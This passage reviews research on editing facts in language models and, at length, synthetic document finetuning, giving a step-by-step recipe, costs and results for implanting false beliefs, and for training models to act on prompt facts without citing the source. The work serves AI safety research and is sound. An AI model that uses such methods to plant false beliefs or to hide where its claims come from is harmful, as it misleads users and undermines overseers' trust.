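Conditionalization gives an answer about Obama and Trudeau, but the answer depends on very small credences. Suppose a model is nearly certain of both men's nationalities, but assigns a probability of 0.004 to Trudeau being American and 0.001 to Obama being Canadian. If it treats the two questions as independent and ignores other countries, the edit should leave it about 80% sure that both men are American. If we swap the two probabilities, it should be about 80% sure that both are Canadian. A tester who hasn't measured these credences can't tell which answer is right for that model.

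Hase and colleagues illustrate this dependence on background beliefs with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple should count in its favour, which sounds absurd. If every raven so far were black and the apple were the last object left to inspect, it would prove the claim, but if billions of objects remained, it would be almost worthless as evidence. Two rational agents with different beliefs about how many objects remain can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had considered a model's background beliefs when judging its answers. This seems too strong, since RippleEdits and MQuAKE exclude questions that rely on facts the model couldn't recall. But their filters test only whether the model can state those facts, not how confident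 it is in them or in the alternatives.

Even if a tester knew the right credence, writing it into the weights would be hard. A model can express 80% confidence in an answer by giving it a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to the same answer followed by "I am 80% sure of it". No one knows which of these two ways a given model uses. Raising the answer's probability to 0.95 may not change the model's stated confidence. Training on the answer followed by a statement of confidence also makes the answer certain, because the text begins with it. The usual loss keeps falling until the target's probability reaches 1, so minimizing it pushes the probability past 0.95.

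### Whether a few gradient steps revise a belief

If a model can hold coherent beliefs, some setting of its weights should correspond to accepting a new fact and adjusting everything else to fit. Hase and colleagues doubt that the usual procedure finds that setting. They question whether a few gradient steps that make "Cowboy Carter" more probable as the name of Beyoncé's last album rationally update what the model knows about her. These steps are more next-token prediction, and earlier training never taught the model to revise its beliefs. The pretraining text and the human ratings used in later training are both fixed, so neither stage requires the model to take in new facts and work out what else must change.

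This is a reason to expect editing to fail, though it doesn't prove that it must. Hase and colleagues mention experiments in which models, during fine-tuning, sometimes learned more from sources that had proved informative, which is part of rational revision. PropMEND's results also suggest that training can produce something like a procedure for revision, though so far only a narrow one.

Another doubt is whose belief an edit changes. A language model learns from many authors who disagree, and it predicts their text better if it represents what each is likely to think. Jacob Andreas proposed in 2022 that such a model has no beliefs of its own, only those of whichever agent it is simulating. If so, a model could call vipers vertebrates while continuing a zoology textbook and say something different while continuing a medieval bestiary, without contradicting itself. An edit to the sentence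 "A viper is a vertebrate" doesn't specify a speaker, so it might change the answers of the textbook's author, the bestiary's author or both. This could be one reason why edits fail to carry over to other contexts.

The simulator view makes failures hard to diagnose. When an edited model doesn't accept that a viper has a brain, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be correctly imitating its training text. On a related view, the model is a database, and any contradictions in it are the fault of the people who built it. Hase and colleagues think that training with human feedback, which rewards truthful and consistent answers, makes models less like simulators or databases, but they don't know by how much.

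### A Bayesian agent as the standard

Because real facts have such uncertain consequences, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world where they could calculate the consequences. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, using ten relations in five pairs, and made the first relation in each pair influence the second. For example, a person's place of study influences their occupation. A program then wrote sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". It sampled ten versions of each fact, at least six with the correct answer, and added sentences containing "and", "or", "not", "true" and "false". The researchers trained a transformer with 83 million weights from scratch on this text, and it memorized more than 90% of the facts.

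The standard of comparison is a Bayesian agent that learns by counting. Suppose there are m possible schools, and the agent has read N sentences about where a person studied, of which c name a particular school. Its credence in that school is

(1 + c) / (m + N)

An edit counts as n extra sentences, with n just large enough to raise the credence to 0.95. With four schools and ten sentences, none of which names the new school, n would be 246. The agent then works out the person's occupation by averaging over the schools:

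P(occupation) = sum over all schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

One edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied from "scions" to "san salvador university". Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of people from Scions are Hollywood producers and 10% are politicians, and that these figures are reversed for San Salvador. If the agent's credence before the edit is 0.8 in Scions and 0.2 in San Salvador, its credence that Coates is a producer is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the edit raises its credence in San Salvador to 0.95, its credence that she is a politician becomes 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67.

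In the test, her most likely occupation also changed from producer to politician, but the edited language model did not make the same change. It gave the new school a high probability but did not treat the sentence saying she had studied there as true.

The researchers made the edits by applying rank-one LoRA to the feed-forward layers and taking 40 gradient steps to raise the target's probability. The next table gives the averages, with separate figures for edits that should have changed the answer to the second fact. An error is the absolute difference between the model's probability and the Bayesian agent's.

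| Measure | All edits: before | After | Second answer should change: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: answer matches the agent's | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Second fact about the subject: answer matches | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| Same relation, other subjects: answer matches | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Edited fact: average error | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Second fact: average error | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
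| Gap between completing a statement and calling it true | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

These edits did very well on the usual measures, always succeeding and barely affecting other subjects. But when the second answer should have changed, the model gave the right one only 1% of the time.

The last row compares the probability the model gives the new school as a completion with the probability it gives "true" after the full statement. The two should be equal, but the gap was already large before editing, so the model had not really learned what "true" meant. Editing widened the gap. Later tests on much larger edited models found a similar gap between completing statements and judging them.

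The 1% figure may be too harsh, because the language model had also read about ten sentences that stated Coates's occupation directly. Under the formula above, the Bayesian agent uses such sentences only to learn what people from each school tend to do. That is appropriate if the program draws every sentence about her occupation afresh from the distribution for her school. In the real world, someone who had read several times that Coates was a producer would reasonably still believe it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible and that a larger language model might do better. Still, the experiment shows that the edits did not reflect a dependence present in the training text.

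### What would count as a belief

One reply to these doubts is to define belief by behaviour, so that a model believes a claim if it consistently acts as if the claim were true. Researchers who implanted facts with synthetic documents adopted this definition in 2025. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* defends a similar approach by applying Dennett's strategy to language models. It argues that researchers already describe their experiments in terms of beliefs and goals, and that this is the best available way to explain what the models do. One reader objected that people who say a thermostat "wants" a warm room don't expect it to make long-term plans. The reader argued that people use a different version of the strategy for each kind of system, so applying it to language models predicts less than it seems to. A follow-up post, *Tools Agents and Sycophantic Things*, treats descriptions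 in terms of beliefs and goals as helpful labels that often have to be combined with explanations based on a system's design.

Under the behavioural definition, an editor can measure the simulator problem by checking whether the model gives the new answer about vipers in a textbook passage, a story and ordinary conversation. The definition helps less with many possible worlds, because someone still has to decide which behaviour accords with the claim.

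In *Are language models rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Hase, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that a belief is an inner state whose standard of correctness is truth. A false belief is wrong simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Carrying information is not enough for belief, since tracks in the snow carry information about local wildlife but the snow has no beliefs about it. Pretraining shapes a model's inner states to predict text, so even an accurate inner picture of the world is correct only in so far as it helps with prediction. On this argument, a model with no further training has no beliefs and is "arational", like a toaster, rather than irrational. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for these inner states and so turn them into beliefs.

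On this account, the transformer in the Bayesian test may have had no beliefs to revise, because it had no training for truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues allow, however, that carefully chosen training text might supply the connection to truth. The status of an edit is also unclear, because editing rewards the target completion whether or not it is true, which makes it more like pretraining than like training for truthfulness.

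Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we can't infer how a model works from what training rewards. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some areas. A model might also track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. They propose looking inside the model to find out, because its behaviour offers limited evidence. We can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by asking which one they would rather win a dollar on, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. They set four requirements for an inner representation to count as belief-like.

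| Requirement | What it means | Applied to the viper |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on facts the model should know | It marks ordinary facts about animals as true |
| Coherence | It agrees across rewordings and logical combinations | It marks "Vipers are not vertebrates" as false if it marks "Vipers are vertebrates" as true |
| Uniformity | It works the same way for different subjects | The same method of reading it works for vipers and for Chile |
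| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Altering it changes answers that depend on vipers being vertebrates |

A probe that reads a model's inner states can sort true statements from false ones accurately without detecting truth itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that did this with more than 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had probably found some other property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and check whether the model's answers change. If they shift the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper for the rain, the representation was probably guiding its advice.

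Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement leaves room for implanted falsehoods, because they propose first establishing a method for detecting beliefs on facts the model should know and then using it to look for false beliefs. All four of their requirements come in degrees, so an edit could produce something more belief-like than a fixed reply to one prompt but less belief-like than the model's representation of an ordinary fact. They also hesitate to require that beliefs change consistently while gradient descent is altering the weights. On this view, an edit that fails Hase and colleagues' Bayesian test might still leave the model with a belief, though the failure would count against its coherence with the model's other beliefs.

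Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching a model's internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretability should start from behaviour. The failure of probes on negated statements supports the claim that these methods are fragile. But behavioural tests of editing have also failed. For example, near-perfect scores fell sharply once models had to write their answers freely. In 2025, researchers measuring how deeply a model believed an implanted fact used both internal and behavioural evidence.

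## Training on documents written as if the fact were true (2025 to 2026)

Hase and colleagues objected that a typical edit request contains only a prompt and a target, and leaves out who made the claim, what evidence supports it and what else would have to be true. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) supplies this context through training text. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news reports, textbook chapters and office memos, that treat the chosen fact as true. Researchers then fine-tune another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

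As in a single-sentence edit, training raises the log-probability of each target token given the tokens before it. But every token of every document is now a target, whereas a single-sentence edit has only a few. Gradient descent updates the weights without a learned optimiser or a formula for rewriting a layer.

The simplified model with one trainable layer suggests why training on many varied documents could help. In that model, a training step's effect on another sentence depends on the prediction error and on how similar the two sentences' features are. If "A viper is a vertebrate" is the only training sentence, the probability of "A viper has a brain" changes only to the extent that the two sentences' features are similar. A large set of documents can include a vet's report on a viper's brain, whose features are much closer to those of the entailed statement, so training on the report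 is almost like training on the statement itself. The prediction error also suggests why repetition has limits. Once the model gives a sentence a probability of 0.99, another copy has about a hundredth of the effect that the first copy had when the probability was near zero, but a new kind of document still has a large error.

### From one statement to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described a general procedure for SDF, based on two earlier projects at Anthropic. They wanted it for AI safety research, where control over a model's beliefs could help people to study misaligned models, limit dangerous knowledge and detect misbehaviour. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined the procedure. Suppose an editor wants a model to believe that vipers stop producing venom in winter,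 which is false. The steps are:

1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true. It might describe the hormone that shuts down the venom glands in October, the zoologist who discovered it and the effect on hospitals. Summarise it as a list of key facts.
2. For each key fact, have a language model list types of document that might mention it, such as a zoo handbook, a hiking blog or a hospital memo.
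3. Have it turn each type into specific ideas, for example a memo explaining why the hospital orders less antivenom for December.
4. Have it write several documents for each idea, with the universe context in its prompt.
5. Have it criticise and revise each document, removing leftover placeholders for names and any statement of the true fact.
6. Put the same marker, the word DOCTAG, in front of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
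7. Fine-tune a chat model on the mixture, usually with LoRA.

Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each (20 million tokens in total) and 40,000 web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper model. At eight documents per step, one pass through the synthetic documents alone takes 5,000 steps, compared with at most 100 for the single-sentence edits of 2021.

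The universe context addresses a problem that Hase and colleagues had raised, that one fact is consistent with many possible worlds. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, a year on Earth might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. The editor still has to choose between these worlds, but a universe context can specify which one was chosen, so that all the documents describe the same world.

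The marker is meant to keep the model from mentioning the fact in unrelated contexts. It is part of the input, but the loss excludes it, so training doesn't teach the model to produce it. The loss on a document's first token is −log P(first token | DOCTAG). Since the marker always comes before text about vipers, the model can learn to bring up vipers after the marker and not elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues found that without the marker and the web pages, models sometimes mentioned the implanted subject when answering barely related questions.

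Wang and colleagues at first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the drafts had not received the universe context. Some drafts therefore contradicted the context, and revision had been removing those contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision helped but a second did not.

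### Which facts took hold

Wang and colleagues tried to implant twelve false facts, four in each of three categories. They worked mainly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and repeated the tests on other models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini.

| Category | Example of an implanted fact | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | President Trump announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway | He announced a $500 billion project called Stargate |
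| Event before the data ends | Saudi Arabia is one of twelve nations bidding for the 2034 World Cup | It was the only bidder |
| Egregiously false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | It follows an inverse square law |

Two of the four measures were multiple-choice tests. One tested detailed knowledge about the implanted fact, and the other included the true and false versions as competing options. The third used open questions, and another language model judged whether the answer fitted the false version better than the true one. In the fourth and strictest, the model was given full descriptions of both versions and had to reason about which was more likely to be true.

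Training moved the models towards the implanted version in all three categories on the first three measures. On the fourth, scores fell steadily as the facts became less plausible and were lowest for the egregious ones. After training on the gravity documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but it recognised the law as false when it saw both descriptions. Wang and colleagues concluded that SDF could implant all but the most implausible facts.

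The results for recent events are less impressive than they look, because the researchers picked surprising news and the untrained model sometimes already gave the false version a higher probability. The scores on open questions about both kinds of event also leave out the cases where the model declined to answer, which happened about 20% of the time with the trained model and about 50% with the untrained one.

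Further checks suggested that the beliefs were not tied to one style of question. The scores were about the same in other languages, and later training on mathematics did not reduce them. When Wang and colleagues told a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, its score on the strictest measure fell only slightly. When the prompt described the true version, the model reversed its choices between the two versions in the multiple-choice test, though its other scores fell less.

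They also trained a probe on 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish translations. Its direction for "true" was the average activation for the correct translations minus the average for the incorrect ones. The probe was about 95% accurate on other simple statements about cities and the sizes of numbers. For most implanted facts, it gave the false version a higher truth score than the real one. This is some evidence of a change inside the model, although earlier probes had sometimes detected a property that merely coincided with truth.

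Putting the universe context in the prompt, with no training, was at least as effective as SDF at getting the model to accept the plausible facts, but much less effective for the egregious ones.

### What makes the documents work

To test how the variety of documents matters, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the universe context. Variety made little difference on direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved scores when the model had to reason about something the fact affects only indirectly, such as the maintenance budget of a bakery that bakes its cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Wang and colleagues had found paraphrases about as good as documents, but on the measure that shows the model both versions of the fact. Paraphrases therefore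 seem to be enough for the model to recognise a fact, but not to use it in reasoning.

In tests with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, the more plausible facts scored high on the simpler measures, while the egregious facts kept improving with more documents. Repeating a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps worked well for the plausible facts. For one implausible fact, though, the score on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated ones.

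The success of training was fairly predictable from the original model's answers. Across 24 facts, the model's rating of a fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a weak predictor. The probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions was a much better one, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures (r² near 0.6). The same number of documents can therefore produce quite different degrees of belief, depending on the model's beliefs before training.

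More surprisingly, the documents' realism hardly mattered. Documents worked better when they agreed with the universe context and stated its content clearly, but attributing the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Slocum and colleagues also tried putting a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and in another version the notice identified the false parts as well. The notices weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, although the model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked.

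The training loss helps explain this, because a notice at the top is only context for the tokens that follow, and training still raises the probability of every false sentence below it. The fact also carries over when researchers test the model without the DOCTAG prefix. But a prefix can sometimes keep a fact from carrying over. When the researchers trained on chats whose instructions said that the fact was false and that the model must pretend otherwise, the belief did not appear once they removed the instructions. They suggest that such training changes how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. This fits the simulator view, in which an edit may affect one speaker and not another, but they did not test the explanation directly.

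The original LoRA experiments had not shown what rank is needed to teach a model a new fact. A rank-one change to each adapted matrix was enough, given more training. One pass through 40,000 documents worked much worse at rank one than at the usual rank of 64, but ten passes at rank one produced strong belief. Wang and colleagues found that training all the weights of Llama 3.3 worked better than LoRA.

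False facts were no harder to implant in larger models. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in models from three families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. Belief stayed level or rose with size, and it rose on the two measures that compared the true version with the false one. In the GPT-4.1 series, which they trained on invented chats because they could not train it on plain documents, the largest model showed the strongest belief. Among the open models, the method worked best on Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, possibly because they had developed it on that model. Scores on the two comparison measures were sometimes about 20% lower for Gemma 3 and for Qwen 3 without its reasoning mode. For the egregious facts, Wang and colleagues had found roughly constant belief across three Claude models of increasing ability. These results do not rule out that a much more capable model would notice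 the falsehood.

### Teaching true facts in the same way

Other researchers have used machine-written text to teach models true facts from a small collection of sources. Two methods of this kind, *Synthetic continued pretraining* and Active Reading, make it possible to study the effect of variety in the training text separately from the difficulty of contradicting what a model already knows.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) found that the benefit of rephrasing a small collection of documents shrinks quickly as the amount of text grows, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) attributes to a lack of diversity in the text. The remedy, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and things in the source, then has a language model write about how they are related, so the model being trained can learn from text about relations that the source only implies. Training on 455 million tokens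 of this text gave a model 80% of the accuracy gain it would have got from having the sources available while it answered.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model come up with its own ways to study each document, such as drawing up a timeline, inventing an analogy or testing itself, and write new text using each one. The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on about 4 billion words from each method, mixed with some ordinary pretraining text. They tested it on 3,449 obscure questions from the SimpleQA test that can be answered from Wikipedia, and on questions about companies' financial reports. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

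| What the model learned from | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, without knowing the test | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, knowing the kind of test | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| No training, documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

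Active Reading raised recall to 66%, compared with 16% from training on repeated copies of the documents, and matched recall with the documents in the prompt. Adding more paraphrases soon stopped improving recall. The documents were Wikipedia articles that the model had almost certainly seen during pretraining, so seeing a fact a few times had not been enough for the model to recall it reliably.

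On the financial questions, Active Reading scored up to 66.2% when Lin and colleagues counted only those that mostly require finding a piece of information. Over the whole set, which includes numerical and logical reasoning, it scored far below giving the model the text in its prompt. Training on varied text makes facts much easier to recall, but here the model still reasoned better from text in its prompt than from what it had stored in its weights.

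Facts also interfere with each other. Adding 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia documents to the training set substantially reduced recall of the original documents. To recover it, Lin and colleagues raised the learning rate thirtyfold and greatly increased the amount of ordinary pretraining text in the mix. SDF experiments have mostly implanted one fact at a time, so they provide little evidence about this interference.

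### Recall without use

A model can answer direct questions about an implanted fact correctly and still fail to use it in practical tasks. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. Training on political conversations, by contrast, affected a practical task.

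This seems to conflict with the tests of belief depth by Slocum and colleagues, in which models often used implanted facts in tasks. The kinds of facts tested may explain part of the difference. A model can write a false baking temperature directly into a recipe, whereas a harsh view of factory farming does not dictate any particular action.

Researchers who build models for safety testing found the same gap in 2026. Their models could recall a fact when asked, but their reasoning and actions in a realistic task did not reflect it. In the viper example, a model might say, as its documents do, that winter bites are harmless, and then write hospital software that orders the same amount of antivenom all year. The question resembles the training text because it contains the words "viper" and "winter", but the programming task may contain neither word.

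The standard recipe probably contributes to the gap. The marker and the web pages are meant to stop the model from bringing up the fact unprompted, but a task that never mentions vipers requires the model to do so. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measured the marker's effect in models they had trained to show particular behaviours, such as promoting themselves. With ordinary SDF, adding the marker lowered the score for how clearly the behaviour appeared by 12.8 points out of 100.

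Leaving out the marker, and sometimes the web pages, has made models more likely to act on a fact. Training on the documents several times has also helped. Another remedy is to write documents about the situation in which the fact should matter, such as ordering systems for antivenom instead of snakes in general. Putting the task's instructions before the training documents had the strongest effect, but it made some models answer in the style of a web page and made them less useful as assistants. These last two remedies also make the training text more similar to the test, so success after them is weaker evidence that the model can apply the fact in a new situation.

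Wang and colleagues also implanted a false claim about how people review computer code. The model almost always recognised the claim as false when it compared the true and false versions, but it sometimes acted on the claim while writing code. Putting the claim in the prompt had the same effect, so a model's use of a claim in a task does not prove that SDF has made it believe the claim.

### Two changes to the recipe in 2026

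SDF documents imitate pretraining text, but editors normally apply them to a finished chat model, after the later training that taught it to be an assistant. Adding them earlier would mean repeating that later training for every edit. Nutter and colleagues avoid this with a method called grafting. They train on the documents starting from the weights as they stood after pretraining, θ_base, and record the change, Δ. They then add it to the finished model:

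θ_new = θ_post + Δ

The sum is an approximation because it treats the two kinds of training as independent changes to the same starting weights. For five false facts in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, grafting produced slightly weaker belief than ordinary SDF (82 against 93 out of 100) but did much less damage to the model's other beliefs. Nutter and colleagues also used grafting to implant a behaviour in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, and the behaviour appeared about as strongly as with ordinary SDF.

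The other change addresses the need for a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and a few hundred documents for each. For each document, the training example began with the matching fact in the marked part, and the loss covered only the document:

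−log P(document | fact in the prompt)

The researchers also trained the model on ordinary instructions in which the marked part was missing, empty or about something unrelated, so that its answers to these would stay the same. After this training, an editor can insert a new fact without changing the weights again.

An ordinary model that goes along with a false statement in its prompt nearly always cites the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in either its answer or its written reasoning. On simple questions about facts absent from training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and scores were lower on false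 facts from two public collections.

This model did nearly as well as models trained with SDF on the fact itself on some questions about the fact's consequences, but it gave up the fact more easily when a user pushed back. It also did worse on invented events dated after its training data, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using a fact without naming its source. This raised most of the scores, but it trained the model directly on what the scores measure, so a higher score may mean only that the model had learned not to mention the prompt.

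## How deeply an implanted fact is believed (2025)

A model can act on an implanted fact in one conversation and reject it in the next, so no single score can settle whether it believes the fact. Slocum and colleagues therefore compared implanted facts with ordinary knowledge in several ways. They call the degree of resemblance belief depth, and they test three aspects of it:

- Generality: does the model use the fact in tasks and reasoning where it matters only indirectly?
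- Robustness: does the model keep to the fact when someone argues against it or tells it to think again?
- Internal representation: do the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements?

Generality and robustness are the behavioural evidence that Dennett would ask for, and a realist about belief would also want to see the activations.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 false facts and sorted them into four grades by how plausible a model should find them.

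| Grade | Facts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F); honeybees can fly at over 80 miles per hour |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane; young children dream only in black and white |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
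| Event after the training data ends | 5 | An uprising against the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, failed in December 2024 |

Each fact is a small narrative. The bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and the Kansas story includes a 52–48 margin and a six-week abortion ban that took effect immediately.

As in Wang and colleagues' tests, high scores on events after the cutoff are weak evidence that an editing method works, because the unedited model already tended to favour the false version. The published list also appears to contain an error, since one of its "false" events, the June 2025 shooting of Minnesota lawmakers, did happen.

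The researchers used three methods to implant each fact separately in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that the model reads before the user's question), meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the prompt that did best when the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false versions, which made prompting a strong baseline. For AlphaEdit, which rewrites weights by a formula, they split each narrative into single-sentence edits. For SDF, they trained the model on 40,000 documents per fact.

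### Using the fact in other tasks

For the cake, the tests of generality included the following:

- Downstream task: write code for a smart oven, or build a web page with a cake recipe.
- Causal implication: advise a commercial bakery on safety rules to do with temperature.
- Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a chain of guesses): estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out and so on how hot they run.

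Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer matched the false version or the true one. Slocum and colleagues published the rates as charts without printed values, so the next table describes the main pattern in words. It also includes the robustness tests.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | High, except on egregious facts | Low | High, except on egregious facts |
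| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Clear effect | Little effect | Clear effect |
| Instruction to doubt | Large drop | Fails | Slight drop |
| Criticism of a text | Large drop | Fails | Holds, except on the least plausible facts |
| Debate with a second model | Often gives up the fact | Fails | Holds for most grades |

SDF succeeded on downstream tasks even though they look nothing like its training documents. One subtle fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices matching ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, an effect credited to an invented researcher, Elena Marconi. When the researchers asked for help with a trading algorithm, the SDF model built the effect into its code and cited Marconi. The prompted model did much the same. The model edited with AlphaEdit listed Fibonacci levels among other standard indicators but never mentioned the effect.

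The models also made a Fermi estimate, involving the same fact, of the tuition revenue that certain American universities earn from graduate programmes combining psychology and finance. The SDF model estimated about $66 million and gave the implanted effect as one reason for the demand. The prompted model also cited the effect but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which didn't use it. The judge checks whether the implanted fact appears in the answer, not whether it changed the result, so a model can pass just by mentioning it.

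How the researchers treat unclear answers also affects the rates. Suppose that, out of 100 answers about bakeries, 30 mention 450°F, 10 mention 350°F and 60 give no temperature. In the Fermi test, the researchers tell the judge to class the 60 as ambiguous and then discard them, so the rate of belief would be 30 out of 40, or 75%. In the test of causal implications, they tell the judge to count silence about the false version as agreement with the true one, so the same answers would give 30 out of 100, or 30%. We therefore can't compare rates between these two tests. Even within one test, discarding answers can mean that each method's rate comes from a different set of questions.

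Sutradhar and Roger avoided this in their similar tests on smaller models by computing each rate over all the questions. They also didn't tell the judge which version was false, whereas the judge in the earlier study was told this for causal implications and Fermi estimates.

Their stricter definition of belief, which excludes answers that cite the prompt, makes an even bigger difference. By that standard, an ordinary Qwen model with a false fact in its prompt scored close to zero on all three kinds of task, although it often used the fact. They stated the fact in the prompt without trying to persuade the model, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But the results suggest that prompting matches SDF on generality only if answers count regardless of where the model thinks the fact came from.

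### A comparison that suits documents

AlphaEdit did badly on every test, but it was not designed for facts of this kind. Each edit needs a subject, an old object and a new one, such as "the best temperature for baking a cake", "350°F" and "450°F". One claim from the Kansas story was that the amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin, 52% to 48%. If the edit says only that "the amendment" passed, the model can't connect it with Kansas or with the other edits. If the edit includes the full context, the extra words affect the model's state at the last token of the subject, which AlphaEdit uses as the key. Slocum and colleagues found no wording that fully solved this problem, and making many differently worded edits for each claim didn't consistently help.

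The result therefore shows that a set of separate edits is a poor way to implant a narrative. It is weaker evidence of how AlphaEdit would do on a fact that fits into one sentence, although in earlier tests such edits rarely carried over to the fact's consequences. SDF could produce strong belief with a rank-one change to each adapted matrix, so the result also doesn't show that the weight change was too small. The training text may matter more than the size of the change.

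The study also lacks a like-for-like test of gradient descent on a single statement, the method that editors began with in 2020. The nearest comparisons use far more text. One is the test with 40,000 paraphrases of the narrative. In another, Slocum and colleagues trained on plain explanatory passages with no invented setting, such as a newspaper or a memo, and documents worked better even when the total number of tokens was the same. These experiments support using varied documents, but they don't show how deeply a model could come to believe a fact if the improved fine-tuning of 2025 used only one sentence per fact.

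### Doubt, criticism and debate

The researchers first tested robustness by repeating Wang and colleagues' test, which tells the model that it has just learned something false. In reality, about 59% of Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but the SDF model replied that "according to verified information" it had passed. The AlphaEdit and prompted models both answered correctly that the amendment had failed, even though the prompted model's prompt still contained the false story.

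Next, the researchers showed the models a passage that stated the implanted fact and asked what was false in it. The SDF model raised a confusing objection to a detail about the six-week ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the real error. Models sometimes found the falsehood more easily when told that a different model had written the passage than when told that they had written it themselves.

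This test showed the limits of SDF on egregious facts. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku in the earlier study, the model trained on the gravity documents used the inverse cube law in physics problems but could still recognise it as false. Here it did so when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. The training had apparently added a new way of answering physics questions without removing what the model knew about gravity. Whether the model "believes" the law therefore depends on the question, which makes it less predictable than a believer in Dennett's sense should be.

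In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns trying to persuade the edited model that the fact was false. SDF models mostly kept asserting the fact and often defended it with details from their training documents. In the debate about the Kansas amendment, the SDF model attributed the result to high turnout in conservative rural counties. The prompted model eventually called its account "problematic" but never stated that the amendment had failed.

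However, the published debates about Kansas are not a very hard test. Claude made the weak argument that such a narrow vote could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, and it never stated the real result. Actual evidence had much more effect. Belief in the implanted facts fell substantially when the researchers had a fictional web search return a full description of the true version.

But for most kinds of fact, the unedited model accepted a false search result about as readily as the edited model accepted a true one. Slocum and colleagues conclude that models are generally sensitive to authoritative text in their context. Belief depth is measured against ordinary knowledge, so an implanted fact isn't shallow just because a search result can override it, if search results can override ordinary facts too. This sensitivity still matters in practice, because an edited model with web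 access may soon come across the truth.

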